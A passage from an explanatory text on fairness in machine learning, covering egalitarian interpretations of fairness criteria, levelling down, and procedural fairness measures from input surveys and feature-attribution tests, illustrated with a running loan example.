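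The account also offers a moral interpretation of the impossibility results. Using equalized odds assumes that people with the same true label are equally deserving, while using predictive parity assumes this of people with the same prediction. Heidari and colleagues argue that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given context, so there is often no moral reason to demand both criteria.

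Other researchers match the criteria to principles differently. *On formalizing fairness in prediction with machine learning* (Gajane, 2017) links statistical parity to a collective form of egalitarianism and connects only equal opportunity to Rawls. *The Fairness Field Guide* connects both statistical parity and equalized odds to Rawls, on the assumption that talent and motivation are equally common in every group. Researchers also interpret Rawls differently. Gajane repeats a criticism that Rawls left race and gender off his list of things that affect people's prospects, while Heidari and colleagues count both among the circumstances that, for Rawls, cannot justify inequality. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) argues that the literature on fair machine learning often shows a naive understanding of the philosophy it draws on.

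A deeper problem is that Rawls's principle requires a fair chance to acquire qualifications in the first place, which equal error rates among today's applicants cannot provide. The rates also leave out people who never applied. Gajane cites the philosopher Richard Arneson's objection that some people learn not to aspire to certain positions. If creditworthy people in B expect a refusal and don't apply, every rate in the loan example can be equal even though they get no loans.

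Luck egalitarianism is hard to apply because choice and circumstance are difficult to separate. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, points out that COMPAS used information about defendants' families, social circles and neighbourhoods, which people often do not choose. People may also deserve protection from disadvantages that result from their own choices. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects that strict luck egalitarianism would not compensate people who give up paid work to care for dependants. Binns adds the case of someone who stays in a high-crime neighbourhood to improve it.

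### What the formulas leave out

Suppose two low-income applicants want the same loan, one to repair the van she works from and the other to pay for a holiday. Every criterion in the table treats their loans as equal, because it counts decisions and the data don't record what the money is for. None of the parity criteria therefore measures need, and a rule based on need can fail statistical parity by a wide margin.

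Binns traces this to an old question among egalitarians about what should be equal. Some want to equalize welfare, others resources such as income, and others capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. Most work on fair machine learning assumes that everyone values a decision equally, which may be reasonable for a job offer but is less so for recommendations, where people want different things. The appropriate standard may also vary with what an institution distributes. A test for job applicants seems fair even though some fail it, but a test for voters does not, because the right to vote should not depend on talent or effort.

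Gajane proposes two theories that would fill part of the gap. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted people's shares to reflect their choices and ambitions but not their unchosen circumstances, including natural talent. The Indian economist Amartya Sen wanted to equalize capabilities, which means giving more to people who find it harder to turn the same resources into a good life. Applying both theories would require far more information than a loan application contains, and Gajane concedes that this makes them hard to formalize.

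A fairness criterion that ignores how much a decision matters to people can hurt those it is meant to protect. Heidari and colleagues trained models to predict violent crime in US communities and assumed that communities without a white majority gain a great deal from low predictions. An existing method that limits differences in error brought the gaps in error between the two groups close to zero, but left the worse-off group with very poor average welfare. A model trained to raise that group's average welfare did much better on welfare but left larger gaps in error. Heidari and colleagues invented the welfare figures, so the experiment shows that equalising errors can conflict with raising welfare, but not how often.

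### Fair predictions and just allocations

*From fair predictions to just decisions* distinguishes fairness, a property of the prediction, from justice, a property of the rule that turns predictions into decisions. For example, a bank's rule of lending to the applicants most likely to repay might be just, but its model might underestimate how often women repay. If the bank wrongly refuses a woman for this reason, the error is in the prediction, and changing the rule would not correct it.

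The paper's standard for predictions is error fairness, which requires that errors have no systematic relation to any feature of a person, whether or not the law protects it. A model that was consistently wrong about left-handed people would fail. Because nobody can record every feature, the paper treats this standard as an ideal and suggests a partial check, fitting a regression to predict the errors from the recorded features. The more of the variation in the errors the regression explains, the less fair the model is. The loan scores of 0.8 and 0.2 pass this check because the average error is zero at each income in each group.

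On this view the loan program's predictions are fair, and the dispute over 60 loans versus 30 is about allocation. A lender could use the same scores to favour the applicants most likely to repay or to accept more risk and help people in need, while a lottery would need no scores. Separating prediction from allocation has a practical advantage over adjusting the scores until the selection rates match, because adjusted scores would no longer give the lender an accurate estimate of who will default.

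The separation is not as clear as it seems. Heidari and colleagues treat errors as benefits and harms that a model distributes, whereas the paper argues that equality of opportunity concerns the distribution of goods and so cannot govern errors. When a score decides a loan automatically, an underestimate has the same effect on the applicant as a refusal. Choosing what to predict is also a moral decision. A hospital that wants to treat the sickest patients may predict spending on care instead of illness, but poor patients spend less than wealthy ones who are equally ill, so even perfect predictions would send too little care to the poor.

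### Levelling down

If the lender no longer has to make exactly 90 loans, it can equalize selection rates by lending to more people in B, fewer in A, or both. Cutting A's loans without any gain to B is called levelling down. In the table below, each repaid loan earns the lender 1 and each default costs it 2.

| | Loans in A | Loans in B | Accuracy | Repaid | Defaults | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
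| Present program | 60 | 30 | 80% | 72 | 18 | 36 |
| Cut A's loans | 30 | 30 | 71% | 48 | 12 | 24 |
| Meet halfway | 45 | 45 | 71% | 63 | 27 | 9 |
| Raise B's loans | 60 | 60 | 71% | 78 | 42 | −6 |

The three repairs have the same accuracy and a gap of zero, so an engineer who looks only at those two numbers cannot tell the repairs apart. A lender who looks at profit will prefer to cut A's loans. Thirty people in A then lose loans, 24 of whom would have repaid, and nobody in B is better off.

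Philosophers first raised this objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is good in itself and nothing else counts. Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen imagine a lifeboat with three passengers that will sink unless one goes overboard. Letting all three drown is the equal outcome, but hardly anyone would call it just. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that software engineers have adopted strict egalitarianism by default, because they measure only the gaps between groups.

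Their main example is software that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. Engineers can first reclassify some uncertain black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. At some point the false alarms become unacceptable, and a gap in detection remains. The engineers can close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. This second step makes the true positive rates equal, but it leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and helps no black patients.

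Ordinary methods produce this result because a parity criterion does not fix the level at which groups must be equal. Statistical parity holds if both groups have a selection rate of 0%, or if both have a rate of 100%. Engineers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Changing the predictions the model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain some of those. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for a well-calibrated classifier, the most accurate solution lowers the advantaged group's rate and raises the other's.

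### How often it happens

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example for Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on census data, allowing a larger decision tree than the original. They equalized selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the rate improved for the disadvantaged group and worsened for the advantaged one. A method from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit had the same effect. They also cite a 2022 study by Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

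The toolkit results alone do not show that the losses were avoidable, since the advantaged group's loss might have been necessary for the other group's gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this by setting a separate cutoff for each group. On the census data, they raised women's selection rate to the men's level without changing the men's rate, though this reduced accuracy more than the standard method did. They plotted these results for the training data because the curves for unseen data were noisier.

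This evidence covers a few methods and datasets from 2022 and 2023. It shows that standard tools can level down, but not how often deployed systems do. That frequency is hard to establish because researchers often publish the difference between two groups' rates without the rates themselves. Later comparisons in software engineering can have the same weakness. For example, the 2026 evaluation of FairRF ranked methods by group criteria, and a gap on such a criterion can shrink because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse.

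### What defenders of parity answer

A strict egalitarian can accept the objection and reply that a levelled-down outcome is better in one respect, because the inequality is gone. Few philosophers hold that view without qualification. Most egalitarians are pluralists who also value welfare, so they can prefer equality at a high level to equality at a low one.

Defenders have a stronger case when the good is scarce. If there are only 90 loans to give, moving 15 from A to B gives people in B the loans that A loses. Mittelstadt and colleagues do not count this as levelling down, because one group's loss causes the other's gain. They also accept that some advantages should shrink. If a college has always funded men's sports lavishly and cannot afford to fund women's sports equally well, a fair budget must cut the men's share.

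Levelling down can also be a form of protest. When a lawsuit tried to stop Benton County, Oregon, from extending marriage to same-sex couples, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts had resolved the matter. Engineers could similarly hold back a model's performance for the majority to give a company a commercial reason to improve it for everyone. Usually, though, nobody intends the levelling down or even notices it. The motive behind equal treatment matters too. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, which treated black and white residents equally but showed contempt for black residents.

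Another answer keeps the concern for disadvantaged groups but gives up exact parity. Heidari and colleagues point to "max-min" distributions, which depart from equality only when that makes the worst-off group better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, under which every group must reach at least a certain selection rate, true positive rate or precision. Making the advantaged group worse off does not help satisfy such a constraint. This approach is close to sufficientarianism, and someone still has to choose the minimum.

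The proposal works best where the rate measures something people clearly benefit from, such as the detection of cancer. Loans are a harder case. If every group must have a selection rate of at least 45%, the lender keeps its 60 loans in group A and makes 15 more to low-income applicants in group B. Three of those 15 borrowers would repay and 12 would default, so whether the constraint helps group B depends on how a default affects the borrower.

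## Procedural fairness: what makes a decision process fair

A refused loan applicant may object that the lender asked about her parents' arrests, or that nobody would correct a mistake in her file, whatever share of the loans her group received. These complaints are about the process, and psychologists and philosophers studied them for decades before engineers tried to measure them in software.

### Theories of a fair procedure

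In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker argued that the fairness of a procedure depends on how much control it gives the people it affects. They distinguished control over the process, meaning influence on the evidence the decision-maker considers, from control over the decision. A defendant in a trial has a good deal of control over the process, since her lawyer can call witnesses, but the judge or jury makes the decision.

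*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reviews the research that followed. People tend to rate a result as fairer when they had more control of either kind, and they may accept even an unfavourable result if the procedure was fair. One explanation is that control helps people get the result they want. Another is that a decision-maker who listens shows respect, which would explain why people rate outcomes as fairer even when they can give their opinion only after the decision is final. The loan program gives applicants little control of either kind, because they only report their income.

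Another psychologist, Gerald Leventhal, proposed six rules in 1980 that people use to judge a procedure.

| Rule | What it requires | How a lender could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same procedure for everyone, and over time | It checks payslips only for applicants in group B |
| Bias suppression | No prejudice or personal stake in the result | A manager who dislikes group B sets the income cutoff |
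| Accuracy | Good information | Its program mistakes weekly pay for monthly pay |
| Correctability | A way to change wrong decisions | It accepts no appeals |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns and values of those affected | It never consults borrowers about its rules |
| Ethicality | Methods that fit people's moral standards | It secretly buys applicants' medical records |

These psychological theories describe what people perceive as fair, and perceptions can mislead. A complaints form that nobody reads might satisfy some applicants without improving the lender's process.

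Rawls asked instead when a procedure makes its result just. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he distinguished three cases:

- **Perfect procedural justice** has an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to produce it. If equal shares of a cake are fair, the person who cuts it should take the last piece.
- **Imperfect procedural justice** has an independent standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and nobody else, but it can fail even when everyone does their job properly.
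- **Pure procedural justice** has no independent standard. Whatever result a fair procedure produces is just, as with the winnings from a series of fair bets.

Lending is a case of imperfect procedural justice if the right result is that loans go to people who would repay. If 200 applicants have equal claims to 90 loans and the lender draws lots, the case is one of pure procedural justice, and any resulting list of winners is fair. Equal error rates make sense only in the imperfect case, because an error is a departure from a standard independent of the procedure. For a similar reason, *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) leaves pure procedural justice out of its comparison of justice with group fairness. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) takes pure procedural justice as its model. It places requirements on the process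 that generates the data and sets no separate criterion for the predictions.

### Asking people which inputs are fair

The first measure of procedural fairness for machine learning looked at a model's inputs. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016) started from the observation that people often have a moral sense of whether a decision should depend on a given piece of information. They defined the process fairness of a model with a set of inputs F as:

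process fairness of F = (number of people who accept every input in F) / (number of people asked)

Suppose 100 people judge which inputs a lender can fairly use, and 90 accept income while 50 accept postcode. If a program uses both inputs, its score is the share of people who accept both, which is at most 50%. The score falls to 40% if the ten people who reject income all accept postcode.

People may change their minds about an input when they learn what it does, so the score has three versions. The first uses people's judgement of the input on its face. The second uses their judgement of the input on the assumption that it makes predictions more accurate, if it actually does. The third does the same for an input that increases the disparity between groups. The researchers measured these effects from the data because people are bad at predicting them.

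They asked 100 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, whether it was fair to use each of nine inputs from ProPublica's COMPAS data to predict reoffending. The table gives the share who called each input fair.

| Input | On its face | If it raises accuracy | If it makes black people more likely to be rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
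| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Degree of the charge | 85% | 91% | 69% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65% | 71% | 53% |
| Other juvenile offences | 63% | 69% | 52% |
| Defendant's age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Defendant's gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Defendant's race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

The inputs rank in the same order in every column. Race and gender come last, as anti-discrimination law might suggest, but many people also had doubts about juvenile records, which that law does not protect.

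Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained a model on each of the 512 possible subsets of nine inputs. The most accurate model predicted correctly for 68.1% of defendants, but only 12% of respondents, judging the inputs alone, accepted all of them. Of the models that used at least one input, the fairest used only the number of prior offences. It predicted correctly for 63.0% of defendants, and 95% of respondents accepted it. A model with no inputs was correct for 55.6%.

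In a larger study, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked 200 workers about each of two datasets. The new dataset came from the New York police's stop-and-frisk programme, and the task was to predict whether a stopped person was carrying an illegal weapon. Respondents again preferred inputs directly linked to the question, such as suspicion of a violent crime, to weaker signs such as "acting furtively", and they rated sex and race lower still. Answers were similar across gender and race but differed by politics. Very conservative respondents called more inputs fair than very liberal ones did, and liberal respondents lowered their ratings more when an input increased disparity. A model's score therefore depends on who answers the survey, and the researchers do not claim that these workers are the right people to ask.

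A developer can use the score to choose inputs by looking for the most accurate model whose unfairness (one minus its score) stays below a limit. The 30 police inputs allow more than a billion sets, too many to try, but a faster search is possible because people's objections to different inputs overlap. In the 2016 survey, 79% of people rejected race, so adding race to a model with no inputs lowers its score by 79 points. A model that already uses gender has lost 74 points, so adding race can lower its score by at most the remaining 26. Existing algorithms use these diminishing losses to find a good set quickly. On problems small enough to check every set, their answers were close to the best possible.

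Relaxing the limit can remove inputs as well as add them. On the COMPAS data, the method first selected the number of prior offences, then added details of the charge. Once the limit reached 0.55, the method dropped some of those inputs and added age, which predicts reoffending well but which most people reject as an input.

A program that refuses everybody without looking at any information scores 100% for process fairness, and each added input can lower the score but never raise it. If the lender used rent records to identify creditworthy low-income applicants, its score would not rise, however many wrong refusals the records prevented.

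### Why people disagree about inputs

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) studied why people accept some inputs and reject others. They surveyed 576 people about using ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire in bail decisions, and proposed that people judge an input by eight properties.

| Property | Example of a possible concern |
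|---|---|
| Reliability | Can a questionnaire measure whether someone thinks a hungry person has a right to steal? |
| Relevance | Do school grades have anything to do with bail? |
| Privacy | Should a court ask about drug use as a juvenile? |
| Volition | Nobody chooses whether their parents have been arrested. |
| Causing the outcome | Does the current charge make someone more likely to breach bail? |
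| Causing a vicious cycle | If having friends with criminal records brings longer sentences, more people will have such friends. |
| Causing disparity | Asking about crime in the neighbourhood may harm some protected groups. |
| Resulting from group membership | Someone's race may affect how many of their friends have been arrested. |

Of the 196 respondents from Mechanical Turk, 95% thought it fair to use the current charge and 94% the defendant's own criminal history. Majorities rated five of the ten inputs unfair, none of them a protected attribute: school record (71%), social life (70%), the criminal history of family and friends (67%), neighbourhood safety (64%) and attitudes to crime (51%). In a pilot survey, respondents cited relevance as a reason in 74% of their answers, far more often than any concern about discrimination.

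Respondents agreed least about causes. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their agreement was below 0.5 for every input on whether it causes the outcome, creates a vicious cycle or reflects a choice. It was below 0.2 on the two properties related to discrimination. Yet a single statistical model could predict whether a person would call an input fair from that person's own ratings of the eight properties. Its accuracy was 88% for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the other 380 respondents, whom a survey firm had recruited to resemble the US population.

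Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in similar ways and disagree mainly about the facts, which data might settle. But the disputed facts are largely causal and, as with counterfactual fairness, data alone may not settle them. It is also unclear whether people judge the facts before they judge fairness. Someone may call an input irrelevant because she thinks it unfair. Ratings of the inputs' properties barely changed when the researchers left out the question about fairness, so the question itself did not distort the answers, but respondents may still have had fairness in mind.

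### Comparing the reasons for decisions

In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang and colleagues object that surveys about inputs ignore what a model does with them, are expensive, and give different answers in different populations. They define procedural fairness by the model's reasoning. For individuals, it requires the model to use similar decision processes for two similar people, and for groups, it requires the same for similar people from different groups.

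One way to compare decision processes is feature attribution, which measures how much each input raised or lowered a particular prediction. SHAP, a popular method, takes the difference between a person's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. In the loan example, high-income applicants score 0.8, low-income applicants score 0.2, and the average is 0.47. Income is the only input, so its attribution is the whole difference, +0.33 for a high-income applicant and −0.27 for a low-income one.

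The group metric has three steps:

1. **Pairing.** The tester picks 50 people at random from one group and finds the most similar person in the other group for each. The tester then does the same starting from the other group, which gives 100 pairs.
2. **Explaining.** An attribution method produces a list of numbers for each person, one number for each input.
3. **Testing.** The tester measures how far apart the two groups' sets of explanations are. A permutation test then shuffles people between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones. That share, the p-value, is the model's score. A score of 0.05 or less counts as unfair.

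The loan program passes because high-income applicants have the same explanation in both groups, and so do low-income applicants. Suppose instead that the lender refuses low-income people in A because of their income and similar people in B because of their postcode. All of them might have a score of 0.2, but the test can detect that the attribution of −0.27 belongs to income in A and to postcode in B.

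Wang and colleagues tested the metric on one artificial dataset and eight real ones. They built fair models from inputs weakly correlated with the protected attribute, and unfair models in which that attribute pushed the two groups' predictions in opposite directions. The unfair models all scored 0.012 or less, and all but one of the fair models scored above 0.94. The score also fell as the researchers gradually increased the weight of the protected attribute in a simple model.

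Their counterexample to the survey approach used the COMPAS data. A model with race among its inputs had an average score of 0.619, and its explanations showed no clear preference by race. A model can therefore use an input that people reject without treating groups differently. But a defendant may object to questions about race or family however little weight the answers carry. A lender that judged everyone by their favourite colour could also pass the attribution test, although few people would accept its reasons.

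### What the attribution score measures

The score's main weakness is that it is a p-value. A p-value measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the groups did not actually differ, and it depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the difference. Suppose the average attribution of income is 0.02 higher in group A than in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. In a simple test of averages, 100 people from each group give a p-value of about 0.16, so the model passes. With 1,000 from each, the p-value is below 0.0001 and the same model fails. A model with a gap of 0.08 could still pass if the tester had only ten people from each group.

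Wang and colleagues saw this effect in their trials with 10 to 500 pairs. The test detected the unfair models reliably only with larger numbers of pairs, and the researchers settled on 100 as a compromise between reliability and computing time. With the number of pairs fixed, a developer can reasonably use the score to compare versions of a model on the same data, but it cannot show whether one lender's process is less fair than another's if their applicants differ. The distance between the two sets of explanations, which the tester calculates before any shuffling, would be a better measure of size, though someone would still have to decide how large a distance is acceptable.

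The pairing can also distort the score when data are scarce. The fair model for the German credit data, which has only 1,000 records, scored 0.525 because the 200 records set aside for testing contained few close matches. Searching all 1,000 records for matches raised the same model's score to 0.708. Wang and colleagues recommend drawing pairs from at least 1,000 records, and also tried generating artificial counterparts for people without a close match.

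A test that compares the explanations given to matched applicants can miss a proxy even when the matches are good. Suppose a program refuses everyone in certain postcodes, where most residents belong to group B. A refused applicant in B may have a neighbour in A with the same income who was refused for the same reason. Their explanations match, so the program can pass the test while redlining. If the areas were completely segregated, no close match would exist and the test would probably report a difference.

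Attributions also reflect how a model works only imperfectly. Wang and colleagues cite Dimanov and colleagues, who altered models so that attribution methods gave the protected attribute almost no importance, while large gaps between groups remained. The metric's scores were nearly identical under three attribution methods, but the comparison used logistic regression, a simple type of model on which the methods are likely to agree. Readers can also misread the scale. Higher means fairer, but Bian and You list it the wrong way round in their table of fairness measures.

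### Explanations and control over the result

Neither inputs nor attributions give the people affected any say. Lee and colleagues tested what happens when a program explains its decision and lets people change it. Their 71 participants, in 23 groups of two to seven, divided snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each and kept what they received. Each person entered a value for every item into Spliddit, a public website that runs fair-division algorithms. In groups of three or more, its algorithm guarantees each person at least three-quarters of her "maximin share", the value she could secure by dividing the goods herself and letting everyone else choose first.

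Participants rated the fairness of the results on a seven-point scale at three stages. First they saw only the allocation, and on average rated their own share 5.38 and the group's result 4.79. Next they saw how the algorithm worked and a table of everyone's valuations and allocations. Finally, each person could try out changes, and the group could discuss them and agree on a different division.

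Explaining the rules did not by itself make the results seem fairer. Seeing the table raised some people's fairness ratings and lowered others'. Control over the outcome consistently made the results seem fairer, partly because people learned for themselves how hard it was to satisfy everyone, and partly because they could adjust the division for circumstances the algorithm did not take into account.

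The stages always came in the same order and no comparison group had the discussion alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the discussion. One survey covered both the rules and the table, so the separate conclusions about each rest on interviews. The setting also suited shared control unusually well. Members of a small group can agree to swap a chocolate bar for a bag of crisps, but a lender's applicants cannot decide together who gets a loan, and the nearest equivalent for them is an appeal.

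### The lawyers' objection

In law, procedural justice mostly concerns things such as hearings, reasons and appeals. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, accuse machine-learning researchers of co-opting the term and giving it a "narrow and misguided" meaning. They criticise work that equates a model's process with its inputs. They argue that legal procedure tries to reach just outcomes through repeated steps and close examination of the institutions that guide decision-makers, rather than by specifying a fair outcome in advance. Questions about procedural fairness should therefore address the system around the algorithm, such as whether people can contest its decisions and whether the organisation took proper care in using it.

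Teachers in Houston, Texas, sued their school district over its use of a secret algorithm's scores in decisions to end their contracts. In 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim go forward because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. That complaint would stand even if every input were acceptable and the algorithm treated all groups alike.

The objection also applies to the later attribution metric. Of Leventhal's rules, the metric tests consistency between groups and some kinds of bias, while the surveys address ethicality and, to some degree, representativeness. Neither covers correctability or the accuracy of an individual's file. If the loan program mistakes weekly pay for monthly pay in both groups, matched applicants have identical explanations and the metric detects no problem. A single refused applicant who learned that the reason was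 low income, and could send in her payslips, might expose the error at once.

Xiang and Raji are right that the technical meaning is narrow, but calling it "misguided" goes too far. Legal procedure also restricts what a decision-maker may consider. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues took reliability, relevance and privacy from the law of evidence, under which courts exclude unreliable or irrelevant evidence and evidence from illegal searches. An applicant also needs to know which inputs counted against her before she can contest them. Accurate attributions could tell her this, but a p-value for the whole model could not.

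Later work has moved beyond inputs. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) studies the effects of explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision. Its premise is that people may perceive a process as unfair even when it meets an objective standard. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical study, examines how a government or company decided on its welfare or hiring policy before automating it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) surveys procedural fairness in machine learning but concentrates on metrics built from feature attributions. It also reports an argument from bioethics that patients have a right to an explanation when an algorithm helps to allocate medical resources.

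Engineers can write testable requirements for the parts that these metrics omit. A lender could require that every refusal name the input that counted most against the applicant, and that staff be able to correct a wrong entry and run the program again within ten days. The lender would also need to check who uses this appeal. The original loan program refuses eight creditworthy people in A and 14 in B. If appeals reversed all eight of these refusals in A but only four in B, the true positive rates would rise to 100% and 74%. Nobody would be worse off, but the gap between the groups would grow from 23 percentage points to 26.

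## When a fair process gives unfair outcomes, and the reverse

A lender can approve two groups at the same rate while applying different rules to them. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a program that lends to the 30% of group A with the most savings and to a random 30% of group B. Both selection rates are 30%, so statistical parity holds and the group discrimination score is 0. But savings help only applicants in A. If A had 100 applicants and the lender used B's lottery for them instead, about 21 of the 30 with loans would lose them and about 21 of the 70 without loans would get one, so the result would change for about 42 applicants.

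The income rule in the running example has the opposite problem. Applicants with the same income get the same decision for the same reason, but the program lends to 60% of A and 30% of B because the groups' incomes differ. An auditor who only counted loans would pass the lottery lender and fail the income-rule lender, and one who only compared reasons would do the reverse.

### Training a model to use the same reasons for both groups

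A model trained on real records can have both problems at once. Wang and colleagues tried to separate them in a 2025 paper. They trained a small neural network in two ways on each of seven datasets, six real and one artificial. The first was ordinary training, which only reduces prediction errors. The second added a penalty for using different reasons to judge similar people in different groups. At each training step, this method compares the attributions of matched people, as the attribution test does, but for everyone in the training data. It adds up the absolute differences within each pair and averages the totals over all pairs. If income counts −0.27 for one applicant and 0 for the other, and postcode counts 0 and −0.27, the pair's total is 0.54. The method then adds half of the average to the prediction error and adjusts the model to reduce the sum.

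The table shows results before and after adding the penalty. The process score is the p-value from the attribution test, and a higher score means a fairer process. The gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Dataset (protected attribute) | Process score | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, census incomes (sex) | 0.013 → 0.747 | 0.180 → 0.154 | 85.1% → 84.0% |
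| Bank (marital status) | 0.002 → 0.993 | 0.150 → 0.069 | 86.2% → 83.0% |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.619 → 0.982 | 0.239 → 0.261 | 68.1% → 68.3% |
| Default, credit records (sex) | 0.000 → 0.938 | 0.126 → 0.058 | 79.7% → 79.5% |
| KDD, census incomes (sex) | 0.000 → 0.952 | 0.104 → 0.026 | 94.0% → 92.8% |
| LSAT, law students (race) | 0.422 → 0.808 | 0.201 → 0.063 | 89.9% → 89.5% |
| Artificial | 0.049 → 1.000 | 0.336 → 0.222 | 88.6% → 87.2% |
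| Mean | 0.158 → 0.917 | 0.191 → 0.122 | 84.4% → 83.5% |

On average, the penalty closed about a third of the gap and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The bank, default and KDD figures come from data that the researchers resampled to make them less fair, because the original gaps were below 0.10.

COMPAS was the exception, since its gap grew. The ordinary COMPAS model showed no clear preference by race, so the penalty had little unequal treatment to remove. The other inputs in that dataset are also unusually strongly correlated with race, and they can produce a gap even if the model does not use race itself. This explanation does not fit the law-student data well, because that model also began without a clear preference and its inputs are also strongly correlated with race, but its gap fell by more than two-thirds. A good process score at the start therefore did not predict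 how much the penalty would change the outcomes.

### Biased data, an unfair process, or both

Wang and colleagues then trained models under all four combinations of biased or unbiased data and a fair or unfair process. They measured bias in a dataset as the gap between the groups' rates of positive labels, so the loan example, with base rates of 56% and 38%, would have a bias of 0.18. To remove bias from the real datasets, they re-encoded the records with a method that hides the group while keeping as much other information as possible. To make the process unfair, they reversed the penalty, so training rewarded the model for using different reasons for different groups.

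The re-encoded data contained so little information about the group that the models stayed fair even under the reversed penalty. The researchers therefore added a group label back to the data, either the real one or a fake one assigned at random with equal odds. The table gives the range of gaps for each combination.

| | Fair process | Unfair process |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased data | 0.002 to 0.053 | 0.124 to 0.466 |
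| Biased data | 0.004 to 0.261 | 0.146 to 0.342 |

The small gaps in the top left are almost guaranteed, because a model's predictions can differ between groups only by chance if the inputs carry no information about the group. The results for the fake groups are more informative. Those groups differed only by a coin toss, yet they ended up with gaps of 0.206 to 0.466, which only the process could have caused.

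With biased data and a fair process, the gap was 0.261 for COMPAS and 0.222 for the artificial data, but below 0.07 for the other five datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the process affects outcomes more than bias in the data does. Their experiment can't show that this is generally true, because they chose how strongly to push the models towards unequal treatment, and a weaker push would have produced smaller gaps. Developers also rarely train a model to discriminate on purpose.

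The two sources of unfairness can add up or cancel out. To show this, the researchers switched to logistic regression and set the weight on the protected attribute by hand. With a weight of zero, the process score was at or near 1, but a gap remained because of the data. A weight that favoured the advantaged group widened the gap. Increasing the weight in favour of the disadvantaged group first narrowed the gap, then reversed it. The same pattern appeared in 2,500 combinations of data bias and weight on the artificial data.

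The loan program can illustrate the arithmetic. It starts with a gap of 30 percentage points in favour of A, and the lender then changes its decisions in B only:

| Change in group B | Selection rates (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse 10 high-income applicants | 60%, 20% | 40 points in favour of A |
| Lend to 15 low-income applicants | 60%, 45% | 15 points in favour of A |
| Lend to 30 low-income applicants | 60%, 60% | None |
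| Lend to 50 low-income applicants | 60%, 80% | 20 points in favour of B |

In the third row the outcomes are equal only because the lender treats low-income applicants in B better than those in A.

### What optimising outcomes does to the process

Engineers who train a model for statistical parity tend to end up in that third row. Wang and colleagues applied three existing methods to the biased datasets: adding the gap to the training penalty, limiting the gap, and training the model against a second one trained to predict the group from the first model's predictions. All three reduced the gap considerably. The process scores stayed close to zero, and on the COMPAS and law-student data, where the process had been relatively fair, it became unfair. Explanations of the models' predictions showed that this happened because models that had favoured the advantaged group or neither group now favoured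 the disadvantaged one.

Wang and colleagues prefer instead to remove bias from the data and then train a model with a fair process. Whether this is better depends on the kind of bias. If police record one group's offences more often than another's, correcting the records makes sense. But in the loan example, B's applicants really do repay less often, because more of them have low incomes. Hiding every trace of the group would also hide much of the income information that helps predict repayment. It might also just move the unequal treatment into data preparation, which the process score does not cover.

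A lender can have both a fair process and equal selection rates if it gives up accuracy, for example by drawing lots among all 200 applicants.

It is unclear how far the findings extend. The networks had a single hidden layer of 32 or 64 units, and all the data were tabular. Wang and colleagues report similar conclusions for equal opportunity and equalized odds but give no figures.

### Whether people care more about the process or the outcome

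Psychologists have found that people accept an unfavourable result more readily when the procedure is fair, and according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, this holds in legal, medical and economic settings. Several experiments with software, however, seem to show that the result matters most.

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told workers on Mechanical Turk that an algorithm had decided whether they qualified for better-paid tasks. The decision was random. Some workers saw error rates that were nearly equal across groups, while others saw large gaps, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The descriptions also varied how much the organisation published about the algorithm, who had built it, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. In the 579 responses, being told they had not qualified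 lowered workers' fairness ratings by about 1.0 point on a seven-point scale, and unequal error rates lowered them by 0.4. All the differences in procedure together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

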